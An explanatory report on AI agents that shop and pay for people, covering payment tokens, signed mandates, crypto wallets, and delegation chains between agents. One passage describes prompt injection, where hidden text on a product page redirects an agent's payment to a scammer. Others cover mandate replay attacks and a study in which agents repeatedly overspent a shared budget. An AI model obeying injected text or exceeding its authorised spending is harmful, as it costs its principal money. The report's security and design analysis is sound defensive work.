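# AI agents that buy and pay for people: delegated authority and who answers for the transactions

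## What happens when an AI agent buys something for someone?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as ordering or paying, without a person directing each step. A chatbot can recommend a pair of headphones, but an agent can also order them, fill in the delivery address and pay. Retailers and payment companies call this agentic commerce. By late 2026, shoppers could buy things through agents from Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Google, among others.

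The principal is the person or firm an AI agent acts for, and the provider is the company that supplies the agent. Contract law, payment law and card network rules developed around buyers who make their own choices, so when a purchase goes wrong, a bank or court usually starts with what the buyer agreed to and what the seller did. This approach is less reliable when software makes some of the choices, because the principal may have agreed to the purchase only in a loose sense and the seller may have done nothing wrong.

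### The same headphones, bought twice

Ortutay and Sweet (2026), in *Visa thinks it’s a great idea for AI agents to shop*, describe a customer who wants wireless headphones for under $150, an example from Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer.

A person who buys the headphones by hand searches a few sites, reads some reviews, and chooses a model and a shop. They check the total and the returns policy, enter a card number and press the button. The shop (the merchant) sends a payment request to its bank (the acquirer), which passes it to the card network, such as Visa or Mastercard. The network sends it to the card issuer, the bank that gave the shopper the card. The issuer checks that the account can cover the sum and looks for signs of fraud, then approves or declines the payment, normally within seconds. The reply returns by the same route, and if the payment is approved,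 the merchant ships the headphones. The banks transfer the money later through the network. If the parcel never arrives, the shopper can complain to the issuer, which can start a chargeback, the reversal of a disputed card payment through the network.

All of that stays in place when an AI agent does the buying. The agent's provider joins the other parties, and the shopper only gives an instruction, such as to find and buy wireless headphones under $150. The agent has to decide whether in-ear models count, whether a refurbished pair will do, and whether the $150 includes delivery. It also picks which sites to look at, weighs the reviews and chooses a seller.

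The agent then checks out in one of two ways. Some agents use the store's own web pages, clicking and filling in forms as a shopper would. Others use a commerce protocol, a shared technical format through which the store gives the agent access to its checkout. *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a page of live data from Forter, which sells fraud prevention to online merchants, reports that the first group placed 80% of agent orders on Forter's network in the week of 23 November 2026. A merchant that receives an order through its web pages may not know that software placed it unless the agent signs its requests.

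In the main wallets on offer in late 2026, shoppers still had to approve purchases. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, explains that users of ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI's payment tool, save their card details at the start. When the agent is ready to buy something, the wallet shows them what is in the order, how much it costs and which card will pay, and they approve it with a fingerprint, face scan or similar check. The approval creates a record of what the user allowed, and the card network issues a payment token that stands in for the card details, so neither the agent nor the merchant sees them. *Giving agents the ability to pay*, from the payment processor Stripe, describes a similar process for its digital wallet, Link. The agent sends a spending request, the person approves it on the web or in an app, and Link returns a credential for the purchase,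 such as a single-use card. The merchant still handles delivery and returns.

The table follows the decisions one at a time. In its last column, the principal sets limits beforehand and does not see each order.

| Decision | Person buys | AI agent buys, person approves | AI agent buys within preset limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the request covers (in-ear, refurbished) | Person | AI agent | AI agent |
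| Which shops and listings to consider | Person | AI agent | AI agent |
| Which product and seller to choose | Person | AI agent proposes, person accepts or refuses | AI agent |
| Whether to accept the price and terms | Person | Person, from a summary | AI agent |
| Whether to release the payment | Person | Person | AI agent |
| Whether the payment looks fraudulent | Card issuer and network | Card issuer and network | Card issuer and network |
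| Whether to complain afterwards | Person | Person | Person |

Search rankings shaped which shops people saw long before AI agents, and card issuers have used automated fraud checks for years. Agents now also choose the product and seller and, in the last column, release the money. Shoppers who approve a purchase can check the item and the total, but they may never see the listings that the agent passed over.

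Providers expect users to approve fewer purchases themselves over time. Constantin reports that OpenAI expects users to hand purchases over to their agents entirely, with limits on spending, categories or time periods. Stripe plans similar controls for Link. Forestell thinks most transactions will include a human at first, but he asked people to imagine approving a thousand of them, until the agent asks whether they want it to stop checking with them.

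### Accountability in five parts

Whether any of this leaves someone answerable depends on what being answerable involves. Accountability, as the term applies to these transactions, is five separate abilities:

- Identify: name the legal person responsible, meaning a human being or an organisation that can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued.
- Reconstruct: establish afterwards what happened, from the principal's instruction through the pages the agent read to the payment.
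- Intervene: stop or correct the transaction in time, before the goods ship or the payment reaches finality, the point after which the system that carried it can no longer reverse it.
- Sanction: impose a cost on whoever was responsible, such as a fine, a lost licence or exclusion from a card network.
- Compensate: get the money back to the person who lost it.

A transaction can have some of these and lack others. A shop that refunds unwanted headphones out of goodwill has compensated the buyer, though nobody has found out whose mistake it was. The approval record in ChatGPT Wallet helps show what the shopper allowed, but it does not by itself explain why the agent picked that seller. Even a perfect record may not help the buyer recover money from a seller who has disappeared.

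### Why an AI agent is not a legal agent

The word "agent" is confusing here because lawyers have used it for centuries in a different sense. A legal agent is a person or company with legal power to act for another, such as an employee who orders supplies for a firm. If the employee orders the wrong headphones but stays within the limits of the job, the firm normally has to pay for them. It can then discipline the employee and, in a serious case, sue the employee.

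An AI agent does similar work but has no legal personality. The law gives this status to human beings at birth and to organisations such as companies when they form, but the main commercial jurisdictions have not given it to software. An AI agent therefore cannot own anything, make a contract in its own name or be sued, so any claim over its purchases must be made against a person or a company.

### Three ways for a purchase to go wrong

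Suppose a thief gets into a shopper's account with the provider and has the AI agent buy headphones and send them to another address. Nobody with authority over the money authorised that payment. The same is true if the shopper asked the agent only to compare prices and it bought a pair anyway. The issuer has to distinguish these cases from those in which a customer authorised a purchase and now denies it, and Ortutay and Sweet report that banks have worried about fraud claims of this sort. Some of the usual signs of fraud are also less reliable. Three Mastercard executives note in *Inside agentic commerce* (Reiskind, McWaters and Vale, 2026) that a legitimate AI agent may buy at odd hours, across distant locations and in rapid succession, much as a fraud bot does.

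An AI agent can also have genuine authority to buy and still send the money to a scammer. Suppose it opens a listing for the headphones at $89, and the page contains text, invisible to a human reader, that instructs AI agents to pay through a different site. If the agent obeys, it has fallen for prompt injection, which is text planted in a page, message or invoice that an AI agent reads as an instruction. Checks on identity and amount would pass, because the shopper did ask for headphones, the price was under the limit and the payment details were real. A person fooled by a fake shop can usually describe afterwards what they saw, but the hidden text may survive only in the provider's logs, if the provider kept them.

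The third case is an authorised but wrong purchase, which involves no criminal. The AI agent stays within its spending authority and the item is delivered correctly, but it isn't what the principal asked for. Reiskind and colleagues imagine a shopper who asks for the best pair of blue pants under $50. The agent orders teal trousers or, taking "pants" in the British sense, blue underwear.

Some evidence suggests that AI agents often fail at shopping tasks. In the autumn of 2026, Visa sent 22 agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, with 15 shopping trips each. According to *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026), only 57% of the trips ended in a purchase that matched the shopper's needs or at least a suitable suggestion. About 140 of the 330 trips failed, though not all of these were wrong purchases, since a trip could also fail by producing nothing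 useful. The test also covered only three products. Still, many agents misread preferences or did not ask an obvious question, such as whether the television had to work for gaming.

The card dispute process fits this case badly. Forestell told Ortutay and Sweet that Visa would apply its usual tests of whether the consumer meant to make the purchase and whether the merchant processed it properly. He acknowledged that both answers might be yes even though "something happened in the middle." Visa is changing its tokens and capturing more data about each purchase, which should help reconstruct what happened but does not settle who pays for the underwear. Reiskind and colleagues ask whether the retailer, the agent's developer or the shopper should pay, and leave the question open. ChatGPT Wallet preserves a card's protections for eligible disputes, such as a defective item, but it is not clear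 that blue underwear in perfect condition would qualify.

### How much AI agents were buying by late 2026

In September 2025, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, a feature for buying products inside ChatGPT. As Kahn (2025) describes it in *OpenAI rolls out ‘instant’ purchases directly from ChatGPT*, the feature gave the chatbot little control. The chatbot suggested products, and the user clicked a "Buy" button and confirmed the order, shipping and payment details. Instant Checkout started with sellers on the craft marketplace Etsy, and OpenAI promised to add over a million merchants from Shopify, which runs online stores for other businesses, "soon."

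Few merchants sold through Instant Checkout, OpenAI's feature for buying in ChatGPT. In early March 2026 Shopify's president said that only about a dozen of its merchants were selling through AI tools, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. OpenAI removed the feature, on 4 March according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*, and moved purchases to retailers' own apps and sites. Ortutay and Sweet blame the feature's failure on frequent errors and a 4% fee on each sale, which merchants thought too high.

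The next attempt came from the card network Visa, which announced on 10 June 2026 that it had connected its payment network to ChatGPT, so that an AI agent could in principle buy from any merchant that takes Visa. According to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure*, OpenAI would supply the agents, Visa would handle fraud detection, chargebacks and refunds, and users would set spending caps, permitted merchants and approval requirements. Axios added that neither company yet knew what the product would look like. OpenAI described it on 13 November in *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). The company built the wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa and opened it first to US subscribers on its Pro plan. Amazon, however, stops outside agents from buying on its platform, and United Airlines said that week that it would block them from booking tickets.

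The most useful public figure for agent spending comes from Stripe. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026), citing the New York Times, reports that Stripe recorded $20 million in orders placed by AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026. Stripe processed $40 billion in total payments over the same days in 2025, so agents accounted for roughly one dollar in two thousand. This comparison uses figures from different years and omits purchases through other processors, but correcting for either would probably still leave the agents' share small.

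Agent orders on Forter's network in the same period were 197 times the level of the 2025 peak season. Forter gives no absolute count, so the rise could be from ten orders to 1,970 or from ten thousand to nearly two million. The average agent order was $218, against $98 for direct purchases, so the sum at stake in a single mistake is not trivial. Meta's Muse, which launched only in September, placed 53% of the agent orders in the last full week of November.

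Much larger numbers circulate, but most of them measure something other than purchases made by agents. Slashdot's *AI Helps Drive Record $11.8B in Black Friday Online Spending* reports an estimate by the software firm Salesforce that AI and agents "influenced" $14.2 billion of online sales worldwide on Black Friday 2025. Forter explains that such sales include any purchase in which AI played a part, even if a person did the buying. Traffic counts are an even less direct measure of transactions. Wahba cites a 393% rise in visits to US retail sites from AI services in the first quarter of 2026, and a finding that AI assistants account for under 1% of retailers' web traffic.

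Forecasts have been much higher than the orders measured so far. Visa expected millions of consumers to complete purchases through AI agents by the 2026 holiday season, according to FinTech Global's *Visa pilots prove secure AI-driven payments are ready for mainstream use*. At Forter's average order value, Stripe's $20 million would be about 92,000 orders. That figure covers one processor over one long weekend, so it does not quite refute the forecast, but it makes "millions" look optimistic. Shoppers' caution may be part of the reason. In figures that accompany Wahba's article, 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, while 23% trusted it to handle the transaction.

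## How does an AI agent prove that it may spend a person's money?

When an AI agent orders headphones, the merchant can easily check that the payment went through, but it is harder to check that the person whose money was spent agreed to the order, and on what terms. Andrew Shikiar, chief executive of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards such as passkeys, called this question unresolved in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026). Merchants, card issuers and card networks do not routinely exchange information about what a consumer authorised an AI agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). EMVCo, which manages the card industry's shared technical specifications, has released a draft framework for agent payments and asked for comments.

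People give AI agents spending power in four main ways: a shared login, a restricted payment token, a signed mandate and a digital-currency wallet.

### A shared login

The simplest method needs no new technology. A person lets the AI agent use their account at a store that has their card on file. They either give the agent the password or sign in themselves and let it take over the browser. The agent adds the item to the cart and places the order, and the merchant charges the card as usual.

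The merchant's and issuer's records then show an ordinary order from the principal's account. The agent can also do nearly everything the account holder can, such as changing the delivery address. If the principal set a limit of $150, that limit may exist only in their conversation with the agent, and an investigator would need the provider's logs to find it. The investigator might also find it hard to tell from the merchant's records whether the agent, the principal or a thief with the password placed the order.

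### A restricted payment token

The payment token that stands in for a card can be restricted to one AI agent, merchant or purchase. The card network keeps the link between the token and the real card. If someone steals the token and tries to use it in a way the restrictions don't allow, the network or issuer can decline the payment, and the principal can cancel the token without replacing the card.

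Visa Intelligent Commerce, Visa's programme for agent payments, uses card tokens that work only for a specific agent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*. Mastercard's Agent Pay takes the same approach, with tokens for AI agents that Mastercard has registered.

ChatGPT Wallet lets an agent use the payment token only after the user has reviewed the order and approved it with a fingerprint or face scan. At launch the wallet took only US-issued Visa, Mastercard and American Express cards, according to Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*. OpenAI describes it as the first wallet to require such a check for every purchase while hiding the card details from agents. The check is better evidence than a password because it ties the approval to one order and to someone who can unlock the user's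 device. Pogorelec (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, warns that merchants' fraud filters may still block these payments, and OpenAI has asked businesses to make sure their systems recognise legitimate ones.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol helps merchants distinguish shopping agents from fraud bots. An AI agent adds a digital signature to its requests to a store's website, and the merchant can check the signature against a list of known agents. The signature identifies the software, but the merchant still has to find out separately what the customer allowed the agent to buy.

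The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and Stripe, gives AI agents and merchants a common format for building an order and handing over the payment at checkout. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* sets out the payment part. The buyer saves a payment method in ChatGPT, and OpenAI sends single-use payment details directly to the merchant's payment processor or card vault. Stripe's Shared Payment Token was the first product to follow the specification. A single-use token limits what a thief or a faulty agent can do with it afterwards, but a token for $89 at an electronics shop doesn't record which headphones the buyer wanted.

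### A signed mandate

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is designed to keep that record. In April 2026, Google and Mastercard contributed their work on agent payments to the FIDO Alliance, which is developing it into common standards. AP2 v0.2, which Google released with the donation, added support for purchases made while the person is away, according to the FIDO Alliance. Descriptions of the earlier version use different names, such as Intent Mandate and Cart Mandate.

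A mandate is a digitally signed record of what a principal has authorised an AI agent to buy or pay. Mandates also use hashes, which are short strings of characters that software computes from data. The same data always gives the same hash, but a change as small as $199 to $198 gives a completely different one. One record can therefore point to another by including its hash, and if the second record is later changed, the hash will no longer match.

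To make a digital signature, the signer's software combines the text with a secret number called a private key. Anyone who has the matching public key can check that this private key signed the text and that no character has changed since. Linking the key to a person takes other evidence, such as a bank's confirmation that it issued the key to a particular customer.

AP2 has two kinds of mandate. The Checkout Mandate covers what the AI agent may buy and goes to the merchant. The Payment Mandate covers the amount, the payee and the payment method, and goes to the companies that handle the money. Either kind can be open, setting limits for a future purchase, or closed, covering one particular purchase. The person approves mandates on a Trusted Surface, a screen that must run on ordinary code rather than a language model.

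When the person is present, a purchase has these steps:

1. The AI agent, which AP2 calls the Shopping Agent, puts together a cart with the merchant.
2. The merchant signs the checkout, which lists the items and the total. This commits it to fulfilling the order.
3. The agent drafts a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate, and puts the hash of the signed checkout in both.
4. The Trusted Surface shows the details to the person. Once they approve, for example with a fingerprint, it signs both mandates.
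5. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the Credential Provider, such as a digital wallet, which checks it and returns a payment token.
6. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the merchant. The merchant checks the mandate against the cart, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to the same checkout.
7. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of an "Adult Holland Lop Rabbit" for $150. The buyer sees the item, quantity and total before approving. If the merchant later claims that the price was $180, the checkout it signed shows $150. The documentation of UCP, Google's Universal Commerce Protocol, explains that the buyer's side cannot change the price either, because its later signature covers the merchant's.

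When the person is absent, the AI agent signs the purchase itself, within limits the person approved in advance. In another example from the documentation, an agent buying a pair of gold sneakers repeats back what it expects to buy. Once the person approves, the Trusted Surface signs an open Checkout Mandate for one pair of a specific model in a women's size 9, from one named merchant. It also signs an open Payment Mandate for up to $200 to that merchant. Both mandates expire after an hour and include the agent's public key, so another agent that copies them cannot use them without the matching private key.

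The person can now leave. The merchant signs a checkout for $199. The AI agent signs the closed Payment Mandate 13 seconds after the person's approval and the closed Checkout Mandate six seconds later. The agent presents the open and closed mandates together. The Credential Provider checks that $199 is within the limit and that the money is going to the right merchant, while the merchant checks the product. If either cannot evaluate a limit, it must treat the check as failed and can ask the person to return and approve the final order.

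AP2 allows two arrangements for signing on a person's behalf. In the first, an outside issuer gives the person a credential, which the person's wallet uses to sign mandates for any number of AI agents. In the second, the agent's provider collects the person's approval and signs with its own key. The sneaker example uses the second arrangement, with a key labelled "agent-provider-key-1". The signature then proves only that the provider vouched for the person's consent. If the person says they never approved the sneakers, an investigator has to rely on the app and logs of a provider that may have an interest in the outcome.

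Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google, could strengthen this evidence. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, says it links the user to a cryptographic key, often through a check on the user's device, and records the limits the user set. Issuers, networks and merchants can then check the authorisation without relying on one company's private logs.

### A digital-currency wallet

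The last method, x402, can work without cards. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase developed this payment protocol and named it after the web's rarely used error code 402, "Payment Required". If an AI agent asks a website for market data, for example, the site replies with a price and a wallet address. The agent's software signs a payment in a stablecoin, a digital token meant to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar. The site checks the payment, a blockchain records the transfer, and the site sends the data. The agent needs no account with the seller, which makes the method convenient for small purchases of data and computing.

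Authority here means control of the wallet's private key. Gong (2026) points out in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that blockchains let software-controlled addresses use financial services without the kind of account a bank would open for a person. The public ledger shows which address paid which, how much and when, but not who told the AI agent to pay or whether the data arrived. Gong argues that markets will need records of both.

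People can reduce the risk by keeping only a small balance in the wallet, and some wallets can enforce spending rules. People can also combine methods. In a sample from AP2's documentation, an agent pays through x402 while a mandate records what the person allowed. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) describes a win for any single protocol as unlikely, so merchants will probably have to support several methods.

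### What an investigator could establish

The table assumes that everyone involved has kept their records.

| Question | Shared login | Restricted payment token | AP2 mandate | x402 wallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorised the purchase? | Whoever had access to the account | The cardholder who set up the token; in ChatGPT Wallet, also whoever passed the security check | The person, or the provider vouching for them | Whoever controlled the wallet's key |
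| What were the limits? | Usually only in the provider's logs | Limits on the token, such as amount or merchant | The exact order, or the limits in the open mandates | The balance, plus any rules in the wallet |
| Which AI agent acted? | Often unclear | Clear if the token works for only one agent | Clear from the agent's key if the person was absent | The wallet address, but not necessarily the software |
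| Did the payment match? | Only by comparing the order with the provider's logs | Amount and merchant, but usually not the items | Items, amount and merchant | Amount and recipient, but not delivery |
| Can the principal withdraw access? | Yes, by changing the password and ending open sessions | Yes, by cancelling the token | Mandates can expire; earlier cancellation depends on the provider's tools | Yes, by emptying the wallet or disabling its key |
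| Can the principal get the money back? | Through a chargeback, if the card rules allow it | Through a chargeback, if the card rules allow it | Depends on the payment method | Only if the recipient agrees to a refund |

AP2 gives an investigator the most evidence, but only if the records still exist. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the AI agent or the merchant may be able to supply the Checkout Mandate in a dispute, while the companies that handled the payment may hold the Payment Mandate. The specification does not set rules for how long they must keep these records or how an investigator can get them. It also does not cover mandates that one AI agent passes to another.

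### Mandates used twice or in the wrong place

A mandate is data, so software can copy it. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026), based on work at eBay shortly before v0.2 came out, describes two main weaknesses. In a replay, a valid mandate goes through more than once. This can happen by accident. If an AI agent loses its connection before it receives confirmation of a payment, it may try again, and the principal pays twice. In a context-binding failure, a mandate for one merchant or task works for a different one. Checking the signature does not catch either problem, because the signature is genuine.

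Their repair puts a verifier, software that checks requests, between AI agents and merchants. For each request, the verifier computes a hash from the task, the agent, the merchant and the permitted action, and rejects the request if the result differs from the hash in the signed mandate. Each mandate also contains a nonce, a value that the verifier accepts only once. The verifier checks and records the nonce in a single step, so two copies of a mandate that arrive at the same moment cannot both pass.

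Lan and colleagues tested the repair in a simulation with a mock merchant. A basic verifier that checked only signatures and expiry dates stopped none of the attacks, while the full version stopped all of them. The nonce check alone stopped repeated use with the same merchant but missed redirected mandates, while the hash check alone stopped redirected mandates but missed repeated use. Checking a request took about 3.8 milliseconds on average at 10,000 transactions per second.

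The perfect score is unsurprising, since software that rejects every repeated nonce stops repeated mandates by design. The more useful findings are that a payment system needs both checks and that they add little overhead. The test assumed that nobody had broken into the verifier.

AP2 v0.2 deals with part of the problem. A Payment Mandate must now refer to its checkout, and each closed mandate must contain a hash that links it to the open one. Under v0.2, the AI agent should not sign a second purchase under the same open mandate unless it has a receipt showing that the first one failed. Credential Providers, networks and payment processors may reject duplicates, but they do not have to. Much of the protection therefore depends on the agent, although AP2's threat model treats every agent as a potential attacker. Providers can reduce the risk by letting ordinary code, rather than the language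 model, decide whether to sign.

Lan and colleagues acknowledge that even their full verifier cannot stop an attacker who manipulates a legitimate AI agent into obtaining a valid mandate and using it for the wrong purpose.

### A valid signature on the wrong purchase

A valid mandate can also cover a purchase that is authorised but wrong. Suppose the AI agent that was asked for blue pants under $50 takes "pants" to mean underwear, finds a pair for $20 and drafts the mandate. If the shopper reads the screen, they will probably notice and refuse, so the approval step catches some mistakes. If they approve without reading closely, every later check passes, because the signature is genuine, the price is under $50 and the merchant sends what the mandate lists.

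The signature shows that the shopper, or the provider on their behalf, permitted this purchase. It does not show that the AI agent understood the request, compared enough products, or chose this one because it suited the shopper rather than because the seller had paid for a better position.

The gap is wider when the person is absent during the purchase, because the AI agent has to turn a request into limits that a computer can check. One example request in AP2's documentation is for two concert tickets close to the main stage, for no more than $1,000. AP2 v0.2 defines limits on things like merchants, products, amounts and dates, so it can express the price limit, but it has no limit for distance from a stage. Developers can add new kinds of limit, or the agent can list ticket types that should be close enough. If the agent picks the wrong types, the purchase will match the mandate even though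 the seats are too far from the stage. AP2's standard mandates also have no field for the person's original words, which the protocol treats as private, so an investigator who wants to compare the request with the mandate needs the conversation from the provider.

A signed mandate can stop an AI agent from going beyond what the person approved, but the mandate may already contain a misunderstanding when the person approves it. AP2's documentation therefore goes too far when it presents signed proof of the user's intent as the answer to "hallucinating" agents. It is more careful about prompt injection, where it assumes that nobody can reliably prevent attacks and relies on the mandate's limits to contain the loss. The mandate for the sneakers limits spending to $200 at one merchant. A mandate to spend $1,000 at any shop would give much weaker protection.

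Firms had similar problems before AI agents. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), written by employees of a company that sells authorisation software, gives the example of a finance director who acts on a delegation that the firm has since changed. An AI agent can likewise produce a valid signature after its principal's authority has changed, or for a payment that differs from the one a person approved. The paper proposes a system that checks current authority and the exact transaction just before payment. This would catch an outdated permission or an altered invoice, but not a misunderstood request, such as one where the software takes "pants" in a different sense from the shopper.

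AP2's documentation suggests that card networks could settle disputes by comparing the signed Checkout Mandate with the complaint. This should help a shopper who approved trousers and received underwear, but the mandate would be good evidence for the merchant if the shopper had approved the underwear by mistake.

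## What is lost when one AI agent passes a task to another?

AP2's mandates cover one AI agent acting for one principal, but an agent can hand part of a job to other agents. This creates a delegation chain, in which the principal authorises one agent, that agent authorises another, and so on until the last agent makes the transaction.

Suppose a café owner gives an AI agent up to $500 to restock coffee, milk, packaging and cleaning products for the week. The agent has four other AI agents, each run by a different company, do all the buying. The owner chose the first agent but may never have heard of those four companies.

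Some of the owner's instructions can disappear at the first handover. Say the owner asks for oat milk and nothing containing nuts, because a regular customer has an allergy. The café's agent shortens this to "plant-based milk, up to $150", and the milk agent orders almond milk. The milk agent did what it was asked to do, but the purchase, though authorised, is wrong. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a review of designs for controlling what agents may do, describes this risk at every handover, where software may compress, change or drop the context. By the end of the chain, the credential may identify the software but not the user.

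Permissions also need care at each handover. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that an agent's permission to read a document does not automatically include permission to send it to someone else. For example, the café's agent may need to read the owner's past invoices, but that does not entitle it to show them to four other companies.

### One $500 limit, four buyers

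The simplest way to delegate is to copy the permission. The café's agent may spend up to $500 on supplies, so it gives each of the four agents the same permission. No agent has more authority than the owner granted, and a merchant that checks any one of the permissions will find it valid. Together, though, the four agents can spend $2,000. If each of them delegates to four more in the same way, those sixteen agents can spend $8,000.

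| Arrangement | What each AI agent may spend | Most that the four can spend | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied permission | $500 | $2,000 | Nobody enforces the total |
| Split limit | $200, $150, $100 and $50 | $500 | One agent may run short while another has money left |
| Shared running total | Whatever remains of the $500 | $500 | Agents cannot buy if they lose contact with whoever keeps the total |

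When a spending limit is split among agents, their shares must add up to no more than the original limit. The same rule applies when one of those agents splits its share, so if the coffee agent has $200 and engages two others, it can give them at most $200 in total.

Agents that share a spending limit can exceed it even when the balance they check is accurate. Suppose $120 remains, and the milk and packaging agents check at the same moment. Each finds enough for a $100 order and places it, so the café spends $580, which is $80 over its limit. To prevent this, the system has to check the balance and reserve the money in a single step.

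Telling the agents how much is left does not solve the problem either. In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) gave teams of three AI agents a shared budget of 20 computer commands. The teams went over budget in all five runs, using about three times their allowance. When the agents could see the live count, they still went over in four of five runs. They never went over when software blocked the 21st command. Five runs is a small sample, and the budget was in commands rather than money, but the café's agents could plausibly make the same mistake if each had a good reason for its own purchase.

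Splitting the limit avoids these problems, but it can fail when a message goes missing, as Zhu and Wang (2026) explain in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*. Suppose the café's coffee agent sends a $200 payment and the confirmation never arrives. The café's agent treats the payment as failed, takes back the $200 and gives it to the milk agent, which now has $350. The milk, packaging and cleaning agents spend everything they have. But the coffee payment had in fact gone through, so the café has spent $700, although the shares never added up to more than $500.

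Zhu and Wang's remedy is to account for every dollar until someone can prove what happened to it:

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued

Money in transit is moving between agents, and reserved money is set aside for a particular purchase. Reserved money becomes quarantined when the agent sends the payment, and stays quarantined while the outcome is unknown. Committed money has been spent. Forfeited money has been written off by the system because nobody could establish the outcome. The $200 for coffee would stay quarantined until reliable evidence showed whether the payment had gone through, or until the system wrote the money off. In the meantime, the café's agent could not give the $200 to the milk agent. When Zhu and Wang tested the method with crashes, repeated messages and late payments, spending stayed within the limit. The guarantee depends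 on every payment passing through a gateway that enforces the rules.

They also prove that if agents sharing a spending total lose contact with one another, they cannot all keep spending without risking an overspend. If the money is split beforehand, each agent can keep spending its own share. A split limit is therefore probably safer for agents at four different companies. A shared total makes more sense when one bank or wallet handles every payment. For example, a single payment token with a total cap of $500 would work, but not if the four companies paid the suppliers themselves and billed the café later.

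### How authority travels down the chain

Many websites already let people give software limited access to their accounts through OAuth, a standard that lets an app read someone's calendar, for example, without knowing their password. The app instead receives a token, a digital credential that it shows to the calendar service. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), lets software swap one token for another that works at the next service. The new token can identify the agent now acting and, nested inside that entry, the agents that acted before it.

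A token that reaches a coffee roaster could therefore name the owner, the coffee agent and the café's agent. Under the standard, however, the roaster must not consider the earlier agents, whose names are "informational only," when deciding whether to accept the token. According to *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), the standard also lacks common rules for preserving and checking a chain over several exchanges. The draft, by engineers at companies including Oracle and JPMorgan Chase, proposes six ways to do this. Some disclose the whole chain, and others only part of it or only the current agent. A company might prefer not to reveal its suppliers' agents to the roaster, but an investigator might need to know about them.

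South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, extend OAuth and a related sign-in standard so that a merchant can check three things: that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that the person gave it the necessary permission. The design uses three tokens:

- The user's ID token identifies the person.
- The agent-ID token identifies the AI agent and can describe its abilities and limitations.
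- The delegation token, which the person signs, refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do and when its authority expires. It can also include web addresses for checking whether the person has withdrawn the authority and for recording what the agent does.

Before the café's agent could place an order, the merchant would check that these tokens were valid and belonged together. The owner could state limits in ordinary language, such as "only our usual suppliers", and an AI model would turn this into a list of named suppliers for the owner to correct and approve. South and colleagues recommend this step because they consider natural language too ambiguous to enforce limits by itself. Their design is for proving who has authority, so something else would still have to track how much of the $500 remained.

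They also consider verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that a merchant can check without always relying on one central identity provider. The coffee agent could use one to prove that it may buy beans for the café without revealing the rest of the owner's shopping list. But developers would have to rebuild functions that existing sign-in systems provide, such as renewing and withdrawing tokens.

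*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) describes a signed chain designed for handovers between agents. The owner's system signs the first block, which sets the permitted actions, a spending ceiling, an expiry time and the maximum number of handovers (three by default). Each agent that delegates adds a signed block naming the next agent, its limits and the purpose of the handover. An agent cannot pass on more authority than it has. If the coffee agent had a $200 limit and tried to pass on a $250 limit, the merchant's software would reject the token. The agent that finishes the job can add a record of the result and the cost.

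Prakash tested the system with 600 attacks, 100 each of six kinds, and it rejected them all. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the kinds but let through handovers beyond the permitted number and handovers with no stated purpose. None of the attacks involved several agents overspending together. The spending ceiling applies to each token separately, so four tokens for $500 each would all pass. Prakash leaves tracking the total to the software that runs the agents.

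### Taking authority back

Suppose the owner finds a cheaper supplier and tells the café's agent to stop the coffee order. The coffee agent may already have engaged a delivery agent, which can carry on after the plan has changed, as Zhou and Zhang note.

The simplest protection is to make an agent's authority expire. Prakash prefers tokens that last less than an hour to a separate system for withdrawing them, though an agent could still spend $200 many times in an hour if nothing else stopped it. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes an alternative in which an agent's authority lapses unless the agent above it keeps proving that it is still active. If the coffee agent had to send that proof every five minutes, the delivery agent could continue for only about five minutes after the coffee agent stopped sending it.

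Withdrawing authority sooner requires a message to the right agents. A company can cut off the agents in its own system but may miss a delivery agent at another company. It can also cut off too many. If the milk agent has engaged the same delivery agent, cancelling everything below the coffee agent would stop the milk delivery as well. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define the agents that should lose authority as:

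T(e) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

G is the map of who authorised whom, and e is the withdrawn link. The "reach" of a map is the set of agents connected to a principal by an unbroken path of permissions, and the backslash means "without". An agent loses its authority only if every path to it used the withdrawn link, so the delivery agent stays authorised as long as the milk agent still needs it.

The calculation has to cover all withdrawals together. If the owner cancels coffee and milk at the same time, software that checks each cancellation separately will see that the other path still exists and leave the delivery agent authorised.

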